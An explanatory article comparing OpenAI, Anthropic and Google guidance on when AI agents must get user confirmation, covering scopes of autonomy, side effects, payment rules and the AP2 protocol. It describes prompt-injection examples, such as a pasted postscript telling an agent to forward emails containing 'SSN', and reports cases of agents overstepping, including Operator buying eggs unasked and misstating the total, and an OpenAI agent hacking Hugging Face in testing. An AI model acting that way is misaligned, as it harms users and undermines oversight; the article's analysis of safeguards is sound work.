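# Which AI agent actions need the user's confirmation, according to developers' guidance

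## What it means for an agent to ask first

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. Agents now on the market can buy things, send messages, delete files and log in to accounts on a user's behalf. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, each publish guidance on which of these actions an agent may take without asking and which the user must confirm first. This guidance is spread across several kinds of documents, and the three companies sometimes use different words for the same thing, so comparing them requires common terms.

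### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent only produces output, and other software carries out the actions. According to *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, the model "never runs anything on its own". A developer first gives the model a list of tools, describing what each one does and what inputs it takes. When a user makes a request, the model picks a tool and emits a tool call, a structured message containing the tool's name and inputs. For an email tool, the inputs would be the recipient, subject line and text. A program reads the call, performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either emits another call or ends its turn, so a single request can involve many calls.

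Agents that operate a screen work the same way, but from screenshots. Google's *Computer use* describes the loop for developers. An application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot, and the model returns a suggested action, such as a click at a pair of coordinates, with a short statement of its purpose. The developer's code performs the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model.

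In a confirmation, the agent names a specific action and waits for the user's yes before taking it. The confirmation belongs before any program runs the tool call, because until then the call has changed nothing. Sometimes the model asks by writing to the user instead of emitting the call. In other products, the model emits the call and the surrounding software holds it until the user answers. Google supports this kind of hold with a safety system that may label the suggested action as allowed, requiring confirmation, or blocked. The developer's code still has to read the label and act on it.

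Developers can also remove the interval between a tool call and its execution, when the user could be asked to confirm. Anthropic supplies a component that runs each tool as soon as Claude calls it, and Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* directs developers who want human approval to write their own loop for handling tool calls instead. For a few tools, including web search and a sandbox for running code, Anthropic executes the call on its own servers and has usually finished by the time the developer's application sees the response, so the developer cannot ordinarily insert a confirmation.

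### Side effects and reversibility

A side effect is any change an agent's action makes outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published statement of how its models should behave, gives examples that include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting files, expanding permissions and delegating work to a second agent. It also includes generating text, which technically uses up the user's time and money. An agent that asked before every side effect would never get anything done, so any workable rule has to specify which ones need confirmation.

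Developers' guidance most often focuses on whether an action can be reversed. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy an inbox. If the agent archives a message, it can move the message back. If it deletes one, the message may stay in a trash folder for a while, but somebody has to notice in time to recover it. If it sends one, the message is in another person's inbox, and the user can only send another to explain it.

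OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants an agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete six months of old promotional email. In the answer that OpenAI marks as compliant, the agent offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing, and to archive the promotions instead of deleting them. Archiving is easy to undo and deleting is hard to undo, so this change removes much of the reason for asking. OpenAI also prefers changes that the agent can reverse to ones that the user must reverse. Before a step that nobody can reverse, it wants the agent to consider precautions such as a backup or a dry run.

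A step can be irreversible without looking like an action, though. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about a tax credit and mentions a Social Security number. The agent finds a page that recommends a "verification" link with the number and the user's income in the web address. Opening the link would give the number to whoever runs the site, and the user could not get it back. A rule that covered only writing, sending and deleting would not apply, because opening the link alters no file and sends no message in the ordinary sense.

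### Proceed, confirm, takeover, refusal

Guidance can give any particular action one of four treatments.

| Treatment | Who takes the step | What the user's approval does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The agent | The agent does not ask for it | Opening a product page |
| Confirm | The agent, after a yes | Decides whether the action happens | Clicking the final "buy" button |
| Takeover | The user | The user acts, so approval is beside the point | Typing a password |
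| Refusal | Nobody, as far as the agent is concerned | Changes nothing | Placing a bet, where the product forbids gambling |

A single task usually includes both steps that need confirmation and steps that don't. In a set of sample instructions, Google describes an agent asked to send money. The agent opens the payment site and enters the recipient and amount without checking with the user, then stops for confirmation before clicking "Send". Only the step that commits the user needs confirmation, and the earlier steps count as preparation. An agent may also proceed without asking again if the user has already agreed to the action, within limits that OpenAI calls a "scope of autonomy".

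Refusal differs from even very strict confirmation because the user can't approve the action. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025 to browse the web and complete tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained it to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and to refuse gambling and transfers between financial accounts.

The published wording does not always make clear whether an agent should ask for confirmation, hand control to the user or refuse. Google's documentation, for example, gives two different rules for cookie banners. The built-in safety policies require the user to take over. In the sample instructions on the same page, the agent is "FORBIDDEN" from accepting a cookie banner on the user's behalf, but the next sentence requires it to ask the user to confirm before doing so. Read literally, these instructions require both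 refusal and confirmation. Google probably means that the agent should never accept a banner on its own initiative, which makes this a confirmation, but a developer or a model has to infer that.

### Confirmations and clarifying questions

Clarifying questions are different from confirmations. An agent asks a clarifying question to find out what the user wants, such as which of two hotels they prefer, which Anna they mean, or how old a file must be to count as old. The answer improves the plan but doesn't by itself authorise any action. An agent could ask several clarifying questions about a trip and still pay for the flights without asking for confirmation.

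Clarifying questions and confirmations also tend to come at different times. A clarifying question is most useful early, before the agent has put work into the wrong plan. A confirmation works best late, once the details are settled, because the user is approving those details. In Google's sample instructions, the agent asks for confirmation after it has entered all the information and before it performs the final action. OpenAI often mentions the two together, saying an agent should lean towards them before any potentially costly step when an instruction looks mistaken or its origin is unclear. Elsewhere it tells the model to avoid trivial clarifying questions and to assume that the user wants roughly what a reasonable person would want. That advice is about interpreting requests and shouldn't be taken as permission to skip a confirmation.

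### The failures that a confirmation should catch

The first of these failures is a misunderstood request. In OpenAI's example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Confirmation works best for this kind of failure because the mistake is in the plan, not its execution, and a user who reads a proposal to delete every file on the desktop will see it.

An agent can also understand the task but make a mistake while doing it. OpenAI's example for ChatGPT agent is buying the wrong product. If the confirmation shows the item, size and price, the user may spot the error, but they have almost no chance of doing so if it only asks whether to complete the purchase.

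The third failure is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page, email or file are meant to make an agent act against its user's wishes. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The pasted text includes a postscript with an instruction to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward any results to an outside address. An assistant that follows OpenAI's guidance drafts the summary, points out the postscript and asks whether the user meant it, without sending anything.

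Training does not make a model immune to injection, but confirmation can stop an attack that gets past the model, because an attacker who controls a web page does not control the user's answer. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on attacks its testers devised for the visual browser. The model disregarded irrelevant instructions in 95% of cases, but only 67% when the attack required it to fetch sensitive data before leaking it. Those figures are from July 2025 and cover the model alone, without the monitors, filters and confirmations around it, so they do not measure how often real attacks succeeded. They do show why OpenAI wanted safeguards besides the model itself.

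When the model decides whether to ask the user for confirmation, a text that can cause it to forward mail may also cause it to skip asking. A confirmation step enforced by separate software depends less on the model's judgement, which in this case has already failed.

OpenAI groups these risks differently. It puts misunderstanding and injection together as "misaligned goals", because the agent pursues the wrong objective in both, and treats execution errors as a separate category. Its remaining category is harmful instructions, where the user asks for something dangerous. Confirmation doesn't help there because the user will say yes, which is largely why refusal is a separate treatment. Confirmation also fails when users say yes without checking what they are approving, a habit known as confirmation fatigue that frequent requests encourage.

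### What each kind of document can bind

A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, states how a developer intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of the present, so the company's production models do not fully match it. It also says that the Spec covers only the model, which is one part of a product that includes monitoring and other layers. If an agent sends an email without asking first, the model may have fallen short of its specification, or the user may already have given permission in the product.

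OpenAI wrote its specification primarily for people (its own staff, users, developers, researchers and policymakers), while Anthropic wrote its constitution for Claude. Anthropic describes the constitution as an attempt to help the model understand its situation and the company's reasons, and Fortune (2026) reported that during training the model critiques and revises its own responses in light of the document. The constitution does not contain every rule that applies to Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, who wrote it, also want Claude to follow more specific Anthropic guidelines where relevant.

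OpenAI added principles for agents to its Model Spec on September 12, 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The examples above appear in the October 27, 2025 version. OpenAI updated the Model Spec again on August 18, 2026, and its summary of that update mentions unspecified small edits but no change to the agent sections.

A system card is a developer's safety report on a released model or product. Unlike a specification, it can show how often the agent did what its developer wanted. OpenAI reported in its system card for ChatGPT agent that the agent asked first in 91.0% of the test cases where it should have, a measure called confirmation recall, and added that flaws in the test made the figure too low. The figure describes the product at launch and may not hold for later versions, and OpenAI reserved the right to revisit several of the safeguards in the card.

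Help pages describe what a product does on a given date. They are often the most concrete source on when an agent will stop, but they go out of date the fastest because the company can change the product and the page together at any time. In May 2026, for instance, OpenAI announced that it would remove o3, a model from the same family as the one behind the original ChatGPT agent, from ChatGPT that August.

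Developer documentation, which is for programmers who build agents on a company's models, describes working features and also offers sample material. The safety verdicts in Google's responses are a working feature, though developers can switch off selected safety policies, and Google's detection of prompt injection is off unless they switch it on. Google's long list of actions that need confirmation is sample material, because Google offers it as an example of an instruction that developers might write for themselves. The list has no effect until a developer adopts it, and even then it is only text that the model reads and may fail to follow.

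Google's sample function for handling a required confirmation displays the explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. It is plainly a placeholder, but an agent that used it unchanged would tell the user that an action needed confirmation and then go ahead without it.

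## What OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution say about asking

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on how an agent should decide when to ask. OpenAI wants the agent and the user to agree on limits before the work begins. The agent then works freely within those limits, and asks again if it needs to go beyond them or if something looks wrong. Anthropic leaves Claude to judge during the work whether pausing to ask is worth the delay, and expects it to be worthwhile most often just before a destructive action.

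OpenAI's rules on asking are mainly in two sections of the Model Spec, "Act within an agreed-upon scope of autonomy" and "Control and communicate side effects". In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first draft, which started from broad objectives such as helping users achieve their goals by following instructions. OpenAI added the two agent sections sixteen months later, after launching ChatGPT agent, and revised the whole document on October 29, 2026. The scope section kept its main example and its strictness, but developers and users can now override the section on side effects.

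### Agreeing on a scope

Booking a trip or coordinating a software rollout takes many small decisions, and OpenAI accepts that confirming every one would often be impractical. To prevent harmful surprises, it requires a scope of autonomy, a set of limits that the agent and the user both understand. The scope defines which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and how to trade them off, and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. In its release notes, OpenAI compares the agent to a consultant working under a scope of work for a client.

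A product setting can define an agent's scope without the user discussing it. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT is working with a user's coding app, and an option to apply code changes automatically is on. When the user asks for a fix to a memory leak, the agent edits the function without asking first, then reports what it changed. The setting gives the agent permission to proceed, but it isn't a confirmation, because the user has approved a type of change without seeing any particular change.

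OpenAI wants scopes recorded in a semi-structured format that the surrounding platform can check, enforce and audit. It suggests fields for the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and constraints on particular tools, plus free text for additional details. The platform can then enforce some limits itself, for example by blocking a payment above the maximum cost even when a prompt injection has led the model to attempt it. The free-text field offers less protection, because a program can't easily test whether a hotel is "convenient for the office". OpenAI gives this format only as an example and cautions that parts of the Spec describe behaviour still under development, so ChatGPT may not keep such a record.

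Every scope must also include a shutdown timer. When the time runs out, the agent stops acting until the user confirms a new scope, so it can't keep spending money under an approval the user forgot weeks ago.

Until then, the agent may not cross these limits, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest, and only the original user or developer can approve a change. If the agent can't finish the task within the scope, or if a wider scope would substantially improve the result, it must tell the user and ask. For example, an agent with a $100 limit for a gift must check with the user before buying the perfect one for $104. If it could approve the extra $4 itself, there would be no clear point at which it had to stop.

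OpenAI prohibits hacking, deception, acquiring resources, creating sub-agents and self-modification unless an applicable instruction specifically allows them. An agent that delegates passes its permissions to a system the user has never dealt with. OpenAI requires sub-agents and third parties to work within the original scope and to obey later changes to it, including an order to stop. The October 2026 text adds that the model may not get round a restriction through delegation or indirect action, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a comparison of the two versions by the blogger thezvi.

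Telling an agent to do whatever it takes doesn't give it permission to deceive. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case from the 2026 text in which a user tells ChatGPT to get an airline's $150 change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers, but ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

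OpenAI accepts implicit as well as explicit agreement, so an agent may have to keep strictly to limits that nobody has stated precisely. If a user says "sort out my travel for March", the agent has to work out what the user has agreed to before it can keep within those limits.

### One approval for a trip to London

OpenAI's main example of a negotiated scope is a business trip. The user wants to be in London from March 15 to 18, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, flights from San Francisco and ground transportation. The user tells the agent to book everything through a saved travel account.

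Before booking anything, the agent lists what it intends to do, asks for corrections, and asks whether it should start making reservations if it finds an itinerary that fits. OpenAI doesn't show this proposal as a filled-in record, but its contents match the suggested fields fairly well.

| Field | What the London proposal would put there |
|---|---|
| `allowed_tools` | The saved travel account, for all bookings |
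| `latest_time` | 24 hours to complete the reservations |
| `max_cost` | $4,000 in total |
| `tool_constraints` | Flights arriving March 15 and returning March 18; three hotel nights near Canary Wharf; airport transfers and local transport |
| `additional_details` | Non-stop flights, which the agent assumes the user prefers |

The agent came up with the $4,000 and 24-hour figures itself, along with the guess about non-stop flights. The user's instruction to "go ahead and book everything" authorised the bookings but didn't set a price, and the agent's proposal adds specific limits the user can check. The agent is therefore both requesting permission and asking clarifying questions.

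Once the user has said yes, the agent can pay for the flights, reserve the hotel and arrange the transfers without asking again. An agent that confirmed each purchase would ask at least three times. ChatGPT agent came closer to that at launch, because OpenAI had trained it to ask before completing a purchase. An agent product can therefore be stricter than the Spec requires.

However, the user gives this single approval before anyone knows which airline, hotel or fares the agent will choose. A confirmation at checkout would show the actual flight, and the user might notice that it leaves at 5 a.m. or that the ticket is non-refundable. Under the London scope, the user may not see these details until the agent has paid.

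The $4,000 budget also covers the whole trip, so a platform enforcing it would need to keep a running total. A $2,500 flight and a $2,000 hotel booking would each pass if checked separately, even though together they exceed the budget. If the cheapest suitable trip came to $4,300, the agent would have to ask the user before booking it.

Clubic reports that the October 2026 version keeps this example, with the same budget and deadline, and still forbids the agent to exceed the limits, even for the user's own good.

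### Side effects as costs to minimise

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec instructs agents to minimise side effects within the agreed scope, especially irreversible ones, and to keep each action proportionate to the goal. Its list of side effects includes modifying external documents, making web requests that contain sensitive user data, and even generating text. The Model Spec doesn't require an agent to ask before every action on the list, and no agent could follow such a rule, because it has to generate text in order to ask.

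When an action is on the list, a model that follows this section therefore still has to consider whether the scope covers the action, whether the task needs it, and whether a less disruptive method would work before deciding whether to ask. Suppose a user asks an agent to let an accountant see a spreadsheet. Expanding permissions is on the list, but the user has requested exactly that, so the agent can proceed. Keeping the side effect small means sharing only that file, with view-only access. Sharing the whole folder with editing rights would go beyond the request, so the agent would need the user's approval first.

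OpenAI's second concern is "bad surprises", its term for lasting harm that the user might not have intended to allow. To help avoid them, OpenAI prefers that the agent take reversible steps, and that it make backups and do dry runs before irreversible ones. OpenAI also wants the agent to plan for being shut down halfway through a task, for instance by recording what it has done and how to undo it, and by keeping its work easy for authorised people to monitor and interrupt.

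These precautions matter on the London trip because the scope expires after 24 hours. If that happened after the agent had bought the flights but before it had reserved a hotel, it would have to stop with the trip half booked. The agent could prepare for this without asking the user anything, by checking that suitable rooms were available before paying for a non-refundable flight and by keeping a list of booking references and cancellation deadlines.

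The guidance mainly calls for asking when the agent isn't sure what the user has authorised. OpenAI wants the agent to lean towards asking about instructions that look mistaken, come from an unclear source or don't fit what the user seems to want. When goals are unclear, the agent should also minimise the expected irreversible loss from a misunderstanding, which depends on how likely the mistake is and how bad it would be. If an agent is 99% sure which folder to delete, and the wrong choice would destroy $5,000 worth of work, the expected loss is $50, which outweighs the trouble of a short question. If it is equally sure which folder to rename, the question probably isn't worth asking.

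The user may also not have said whether they prefer, say, a faster job or one with fewer side effects. OpenAI wants the agent to settle that trade-off as part of the scope when practical. Otherwise, the agent may make reasonable assumptions, as long as it avoids significant risks the user hasn't approved.

OpenAI's Model Spec also has a much shorter warning in its definition of a tool. It says that some tool calls, such as those that send an email or delete a file, have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and that the model should take "extra care". The warning doesn't mention asking the user. The two agent sections describe what taking care involves, including confirmation and other steps.

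### What changed in October 2026

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains the October 2026 revision by citing models that "take more consequential actions in the world". OpenAI wants these models to use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

The main change for confirmations is that the side-effects section now has less authority. The Spec ranks instructions by how easily others can override them. Developers and users cannot override a root-level rule. A user-level rule is a default that they can explicitly override, while hints in the context can be enough to override a guideline. In October 2025 both agent sections were at root level. The revision moved "Control and communicate side effects" to user level and gave clearer guidance on authorisation and trade-offs,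 according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

The change may make little practical difference, because a scope could already define which side effects were acceptable. A user who wanted files permanently deleted could authorise it under the old text. thezvi regrets the change but reports that Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, didn't consider it a functional one. It does remove a safeguard, however. The October 2025 rules required a model to default to inaction when two root-level principles conflicted, and side-effect control no longer ranks high enough to trigger that default. A developer can also now tell an agent to stop favouring reversible methods, but the instruction has to be explicit, so an agent can't infer from a user's impatient tone that backups no longer matter.

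The Model Spec keeps one rule about side effects at root level. GPT, the Spec's current name for the model, must treat side effects "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when a task appears to be a simulation or a test. An agent that could decide a purchase was only part of an exercise could also decide that nobody needed to approve it. Tests can also have real effects. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* noted OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents hacked Hugging Face, an outside company, during testing.

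OpenAI also added examples in which an agent has permission to act but should still stop. In one described by Clubic, a user has authorised ChatGPT to pay a supplier's recurring invoices under $5,000 without asking. One month, the supplier's bank details change. ChatGPT has to stop even though the amount is within the limit, because invoice fraud often begins with a request to change bank details. The agent has to recognise that the user's approval assumed the money would go to the same account.

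In another example, a user asks GPT to order chicken pad thai from somewhere nearby if it costs less than $20. GPT has access to an old order confirmation that mentions a severe peanut allergy. Although the user has already approved the purchase, OpenAI wants GPT to ask whether to add a note about the allergy before ordering. OpenAI considers it wrong to place the order without mentioning the allergy, and also wrong to add the note without asking, because that would share private health information with a new restaurant.

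Users can also set their own rules for when ChatGPT should check with them. For example, a user who has asked ChatGPT to prevent impulsive orders of sweets may later request a chocolate lava cake. ChatGPT should check once, then order the cake if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for a child's class, it shouldn't ask, because the rule was about impulse purchases. thezvi would prefer to let users make their earlier rules take real effort to override. OpenAI's approach, in which ChatGPT follows the user's latest explicit decision, is simpler, but it makes the rule weakest when the user wanted it to work.

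thezvi's broader complaint is that many of the new examples have answers that several different principles would all produce, so they teach little about hard cases. The invoice example is open to this criticism. Almost any sensible rule would stop a payment to an unexpected bank account. A harder case would be a familiar supplier whose invoice has risen from $1,200 to $4,800, still under the limit and still going to the usual account. The spending limit points towards paying, and the user's probable expectations point towards asking.

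The revision also strengthens the user's ability to interrupt an agent. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI has added a section on human oversight, in which it tells the model not to circumvent monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI has also regrouped the risks, separating manipulation by third parties from failures that originate with the model.

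### Claude's constitution on pausing

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 covers pausing in its passages on autonomous work, which can run for a long time and may involve other AI agents. It has no counterpart to the scope record or the shutdown timer.

Claude's constitution says that stopping to wait for a person's answer can delay a long task by a lot of time, and that Claude should look for reasonable ways to avoid this. For example, Claude might find a way to put the question to somebody, make its choices clear and reversible, and keep working productively in the meantime.

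OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution treat potentially destructive actions as the main reason for caution. Mistakes can spread further when an agent is working autonomously, so pausing for human confirmation is generally most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Suppose Claude is reorganising a company's database overnight and finds an old table that seems unused. It could build and test the new tables, ask about the old one, and leave the deletion until last. If nobody has answered by morning, most of the work will be finished and the old table will still exist.

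Claude's constitution counts confirmation steps among the ordinary obstacles of long tasks, alongside failed tests and denied permissions. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid motivated reasoning toward conclusions that would let it complete some version of the task, and to be especially careful before deciding that a safeguard doesn't apply or that a situation isn't real. Claude may instead report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified. The caution about unreal situations resembles OpenAI's root-level rule on side effects, although OpenAI's rule is a flat requirement.

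Anthropic also says that if an agent without the authority to approve an action relays an approval, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody gave approval, which may be wrong. Claude should check consequential approvals against other available information, particularly when the action is harmful or irrevocable. In the London example, a booking sub-agent's claim that "the user agreed to $6,000" would not by itself have raised the budget. OpenAI gets much the same result by requiring the original user or developer to approve any change of scope.

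### Agreed limits and case-by-case judgement

The two approaches overlap more than their main ideas suggest. Anthropic's description of good professional conduct includes staying within what Claude has been asked and authorised to do. OpenAI relies on the model's judgement to decide when an instruction looks mistaken or when a change of bank details undermines an earlier approval. But an OpenAI model should start with what the user agreed to, while Claude has more room to weigh the interruption against the harm it might prevent.

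Under another of Anthropic's standards, Claude should not take high-stakes autonomous actions that the people it works for have prohibited, or would prohibit if asked. The last part requires Claude to predict their answer, possibly without ever asking them. A correct prediction saves the user an interruption, but a wrong one leaves them with the consequences of a decision they never had the chance to make. Under OpenAI's scope rule, an agent may not act outside the scope even if it is confident that the user would say yes.

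With an agreed scope, users can know in advance roughly what will happen without them, and software can enforce some of the limits. This works best when someone can describe the important risks at the start, as with a budget for a trip, and less well when the risk comes from something nobody thought to mention. Using judgement lets an agent respond to unexpected risks, but users can't easily predict where Claude will stop. The same faulty reasoning that leads an agent towards a harmful action may also lead it to decide that pausing isn't worthwhile.

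Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI is moving towards Anthropic's approach. Channel NewsAsia wrote that the five values in the 2026 revision echo Anthropic's use of a written constitution. thezvi thinks the contrast has, if anything, widened, because the Spec still consists of principles and rules of action while the constitution emphasises character. The new examples give OpenAI's models more discretion about when to ask, but the London example and the ban on acting outside the scope remain.

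The approaches differ most when the user is away. An OpenAI agent must stop once its scope has expired, even if one harmless step remains. Claude has no fixed time limit and should look for useful work that doesn't depend on the user's answer. Anthropic sets a looser limit for when Claude notices that no human is aware a process is still running. Claude may then bring the work to an orderly close, or should at least seek someone's attention before continuing.

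## Purchases, payments and transfers

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all restrict how agents handle money, but their rules differ. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask users to confirm purchases and to refuse transfers between accounts. Google's sample instructions for developers who build agents on Gemini require confirmation for both. Anthropic has published two rules for its Chrome extension, which lets Claude click, type and fill in forms in the user's browser. Under *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, a post from August 2025, Claude asks before making a purchase. Under the *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, as it stood on August 2, 2026, Claude may not make purchases.

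| Product and date | Purchases | Transfers | Trading | Gambling and regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Confirm | Refuse | Not named | Refuse |
| Claude for Chrome pilot, August 2025 | Confirm | Financial sites blocked | Financial sites blocked | Not named |
| Claude in Chrome, August 2026 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, as financial transactions |
| Gemini sample instructions, October 2026 | Confirm | Confirm | Not named | Confirm |

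The guidance is least clear about trading. Google's phrase "managing or moving money" probably covers buying shares, and OpenAI's refusals might cover it too, but only Anthropic mentions trades explicitly. ChatGPT users can start a cryptocurrency purchase from a conversation, through an app made by the seller MoonPay. The app fills in the currency and amount, and the user then takes over to confirm and pay on MoonPay's own site, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and MoonPay Let ChatGPT Users Buy Crypto Without Leaving Chats*.

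### Confirming purchases and refusing transfers

Before it launched ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had already chosen confirmation for purchases in Operator, an earlier browser agent available as a preview in early 2025. The *Operator System Card* describes sorting tasks by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. Its example is an agent that buys the wrong pair of shoes, which could "inconvenience and frustrate the user". This harm is fairly mild, and asking the user to confirm the purchase first prevents most of it.

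OpenAI kept this rule for ChatGPT agent. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests asking it to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The agent had to refuse account transfers, however, because OpenAI counted them among financial activities with "elevated consequences". OpenAI also ruled out buying regulated goods. It has since marked the launch post as outdated, so its current agents may follow different rules.

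The training didn't fully work. ChatGPT agent correctly refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers, 89% of the time, compared with 92% for the GPT-4o version of Operator and 98% for the o3 version. It refused disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling, 97% of the time, but OpenAI gives no Operator figure for these.

The new agent failed to refuse about 11 in every 100 high-stakes requests, while the better version of Operator failed to refuse 2. OpenAI doesn't explain why the new agent did worse. Transfers may be harder to recognise than gambling, because paying a bill, repaying a friend and moving savings to another bank can look much alike on a screen, whereas a betting site is usually obvious.

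Even if the agent fails to refuse a transfer, the money may not move. In a separate test, the agent asked for confirmation every time before completing a financial transaction. This could let the user stop a transfer caused by a prompt injection, but it probably wouldn't prevent one the user had requested, which OpenAI also wanted the agent to refuse.

Google leaves more to developers than OpenAI does. Its sample instructions require the same confirmation for placing a bet, buying whisky or buying shoes. One likely reason is that Google is supplying a toolkit, while OpenAI was setting rules for its own consumer product. A developer using Google's toolkit might, for example, be building an agent for a wine shop.

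However, Google's built-in policy on financial transactions "blocks or triggers confirmation" for payments, retail checkout and regulated goods, and Google doesn't specify which actions are blocked and which only need confirmation. If a developer copies the sample instructions, the agent could ask the user to confirm a regulated purchase, and the safety system could still block it after the user agrees.

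### Anthropic's change from confirmation to prohibition

Anthropic began its pilot of Claude for Chrome with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Claude asked users for confirmation before "high-risk actions like publishing, purchasing, or sharing personal data". Users could approve a purchase from a shop, but Anthropic blocked Claude from financial services websites, including those of banks.

By August 2026, when the extension was available on every paid plan, Anthropic had prohibited purchases and financial transactions "regardless of permissions". The prohibition also covers financial trades, investment advice and the handling of sensitive credit card data. It applies even in the extension's manual mode, where Claude asks for approval before each action, so a user can approve the steps up to the checkout but not the order itself.

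Anthropic gives only two reasons, "for your security" and "to protect you". Neither explains why asking the user was no longer enough.

The pilot suggests a possible reason. Anthropic warned that prompt injection could make an agent carry out financial transactions, and it tested the extension against 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without Anthropic's new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". But Anthropic ran the tests in an autonomous mode with fewer confirmations, so they don't measure how often an attack would have got past a user who was asked about each purchase. The tests also predate the 2026 product by a year.

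The extension also now stops less often. According to Anthropic's *Using Claude for Chrome safely*, its side panel defaults to a mode in which Claude screens its own actions and pauses only when something needs approval. A flat ban on purchases may be easier to maintain in that mode than a rule that depends on Claude recognising when to pause, though Anthropic doesn't make this connection.

Anthropic may also have changed the rule again. Its *Claude in Chrome* product page, as of November 26, 2026, says that "purchases, financial actions, and anything you can't undo wait for you". This appears under a heading about Claude asking before sensitive actions, so it seems to describe a confirmation step. The page is almost four months newer than the copy of the guide that prohibits purchases, so it could reflect a new policy. It could also be a loose summary of the old one, particularly since the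 page also advises users to avoid financial transactions. Users can't tell from the two pages whether Claude will buy something.

### The eggs that Operator bought

In the best-documented case of a purchase without the expected confirmation, Operator bought a carton of eggs. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes how columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, gave it his address and logged it in to his grocery delivery services. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on one site, but the site had a $20 minimum order, so Operator moved on to Instacart.

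Fowler had asked Operator only for a search, but it bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. Delivery, tip and other charges brought the total to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase when his credit card app alerted him, a few minutes after he had walked away from his computer.

The AI Incident Database's *Instacart* page lists a single report of the incident, dated February 7, 2025, so the details rest on Fowler's account. However, OpenAI confirmed to him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which required confirmation before a purchase. It also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that it knew of other cases.

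Another safeguard probably did not apply because Fowler's cards were already saved with the delivery services. According to *Introducing Operator*, OpenAI had trained Operator to ask the user to take over when a task required a login or payment details. Fowler took over to log in, but Operator could then pay without needing a card number, so the only remaining safeguard depended on the model pausing on its own.

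A confirmation might not have shown Fowler the right price, either. Operator reported the total as $19.68, and he thinks this was because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. If Operator had asked him to approve that amount, he would have seen a price nearly $12 too low. He might still have refused, since he hadn't asked it to buy anything, but a user who did want the eggs would have had no reason to object.

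### Approving a purchase in advance

A confirmation at checkout requires the user to be available when the agent is ready to pay. This doesn't work for someone who wants an agent to wait for a price to fall or for concert tickets to go on sale. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of technical rules for agents, shops and payment companies, lets users approve such purchases in advance. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

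AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent first states its interpretation of the request. The user then reviews the conditions on a screen that no language model controls and approves them with a fingerprint or similar check.

This approval produces two digitally signed records, called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the shop what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies how much it may spend. Both are "open" mandates, because the user has approved conditions but there is no order yet.

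When the agent finds shoes that meet the conditions, the shop produces a signed order. The agent then signs "closed" mandates for that exact order and payment, and presents them with the user's open ones. The shop checks that the order meets the user's conditions, and the payment companies check the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable code for these checks, even at a company that uses an AI agent for other parts of the sale. Because the shop signs the order, the total doesn't depend on the agent reading a screen correctly, as it did with Fowler's eggs.

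The user can limit several things:

- the shops the agent may use
- the items it may buy, and how many
- the lowest and highest price
- the cards or accounts it may pay with
- the dates on which it may pay
- the total budget, if the agent will make repeated payments

One sample mandate allows either red or blue shoes, plus one particular pair of socks. An order for the red shoes and the socks passes, but an order for the red shoes alone fails, and so does an order for both pairs of shoes. The budget limit applies to a running total. A platform would need such a total to enforce the $4,000 limit in OpenAI's London example.

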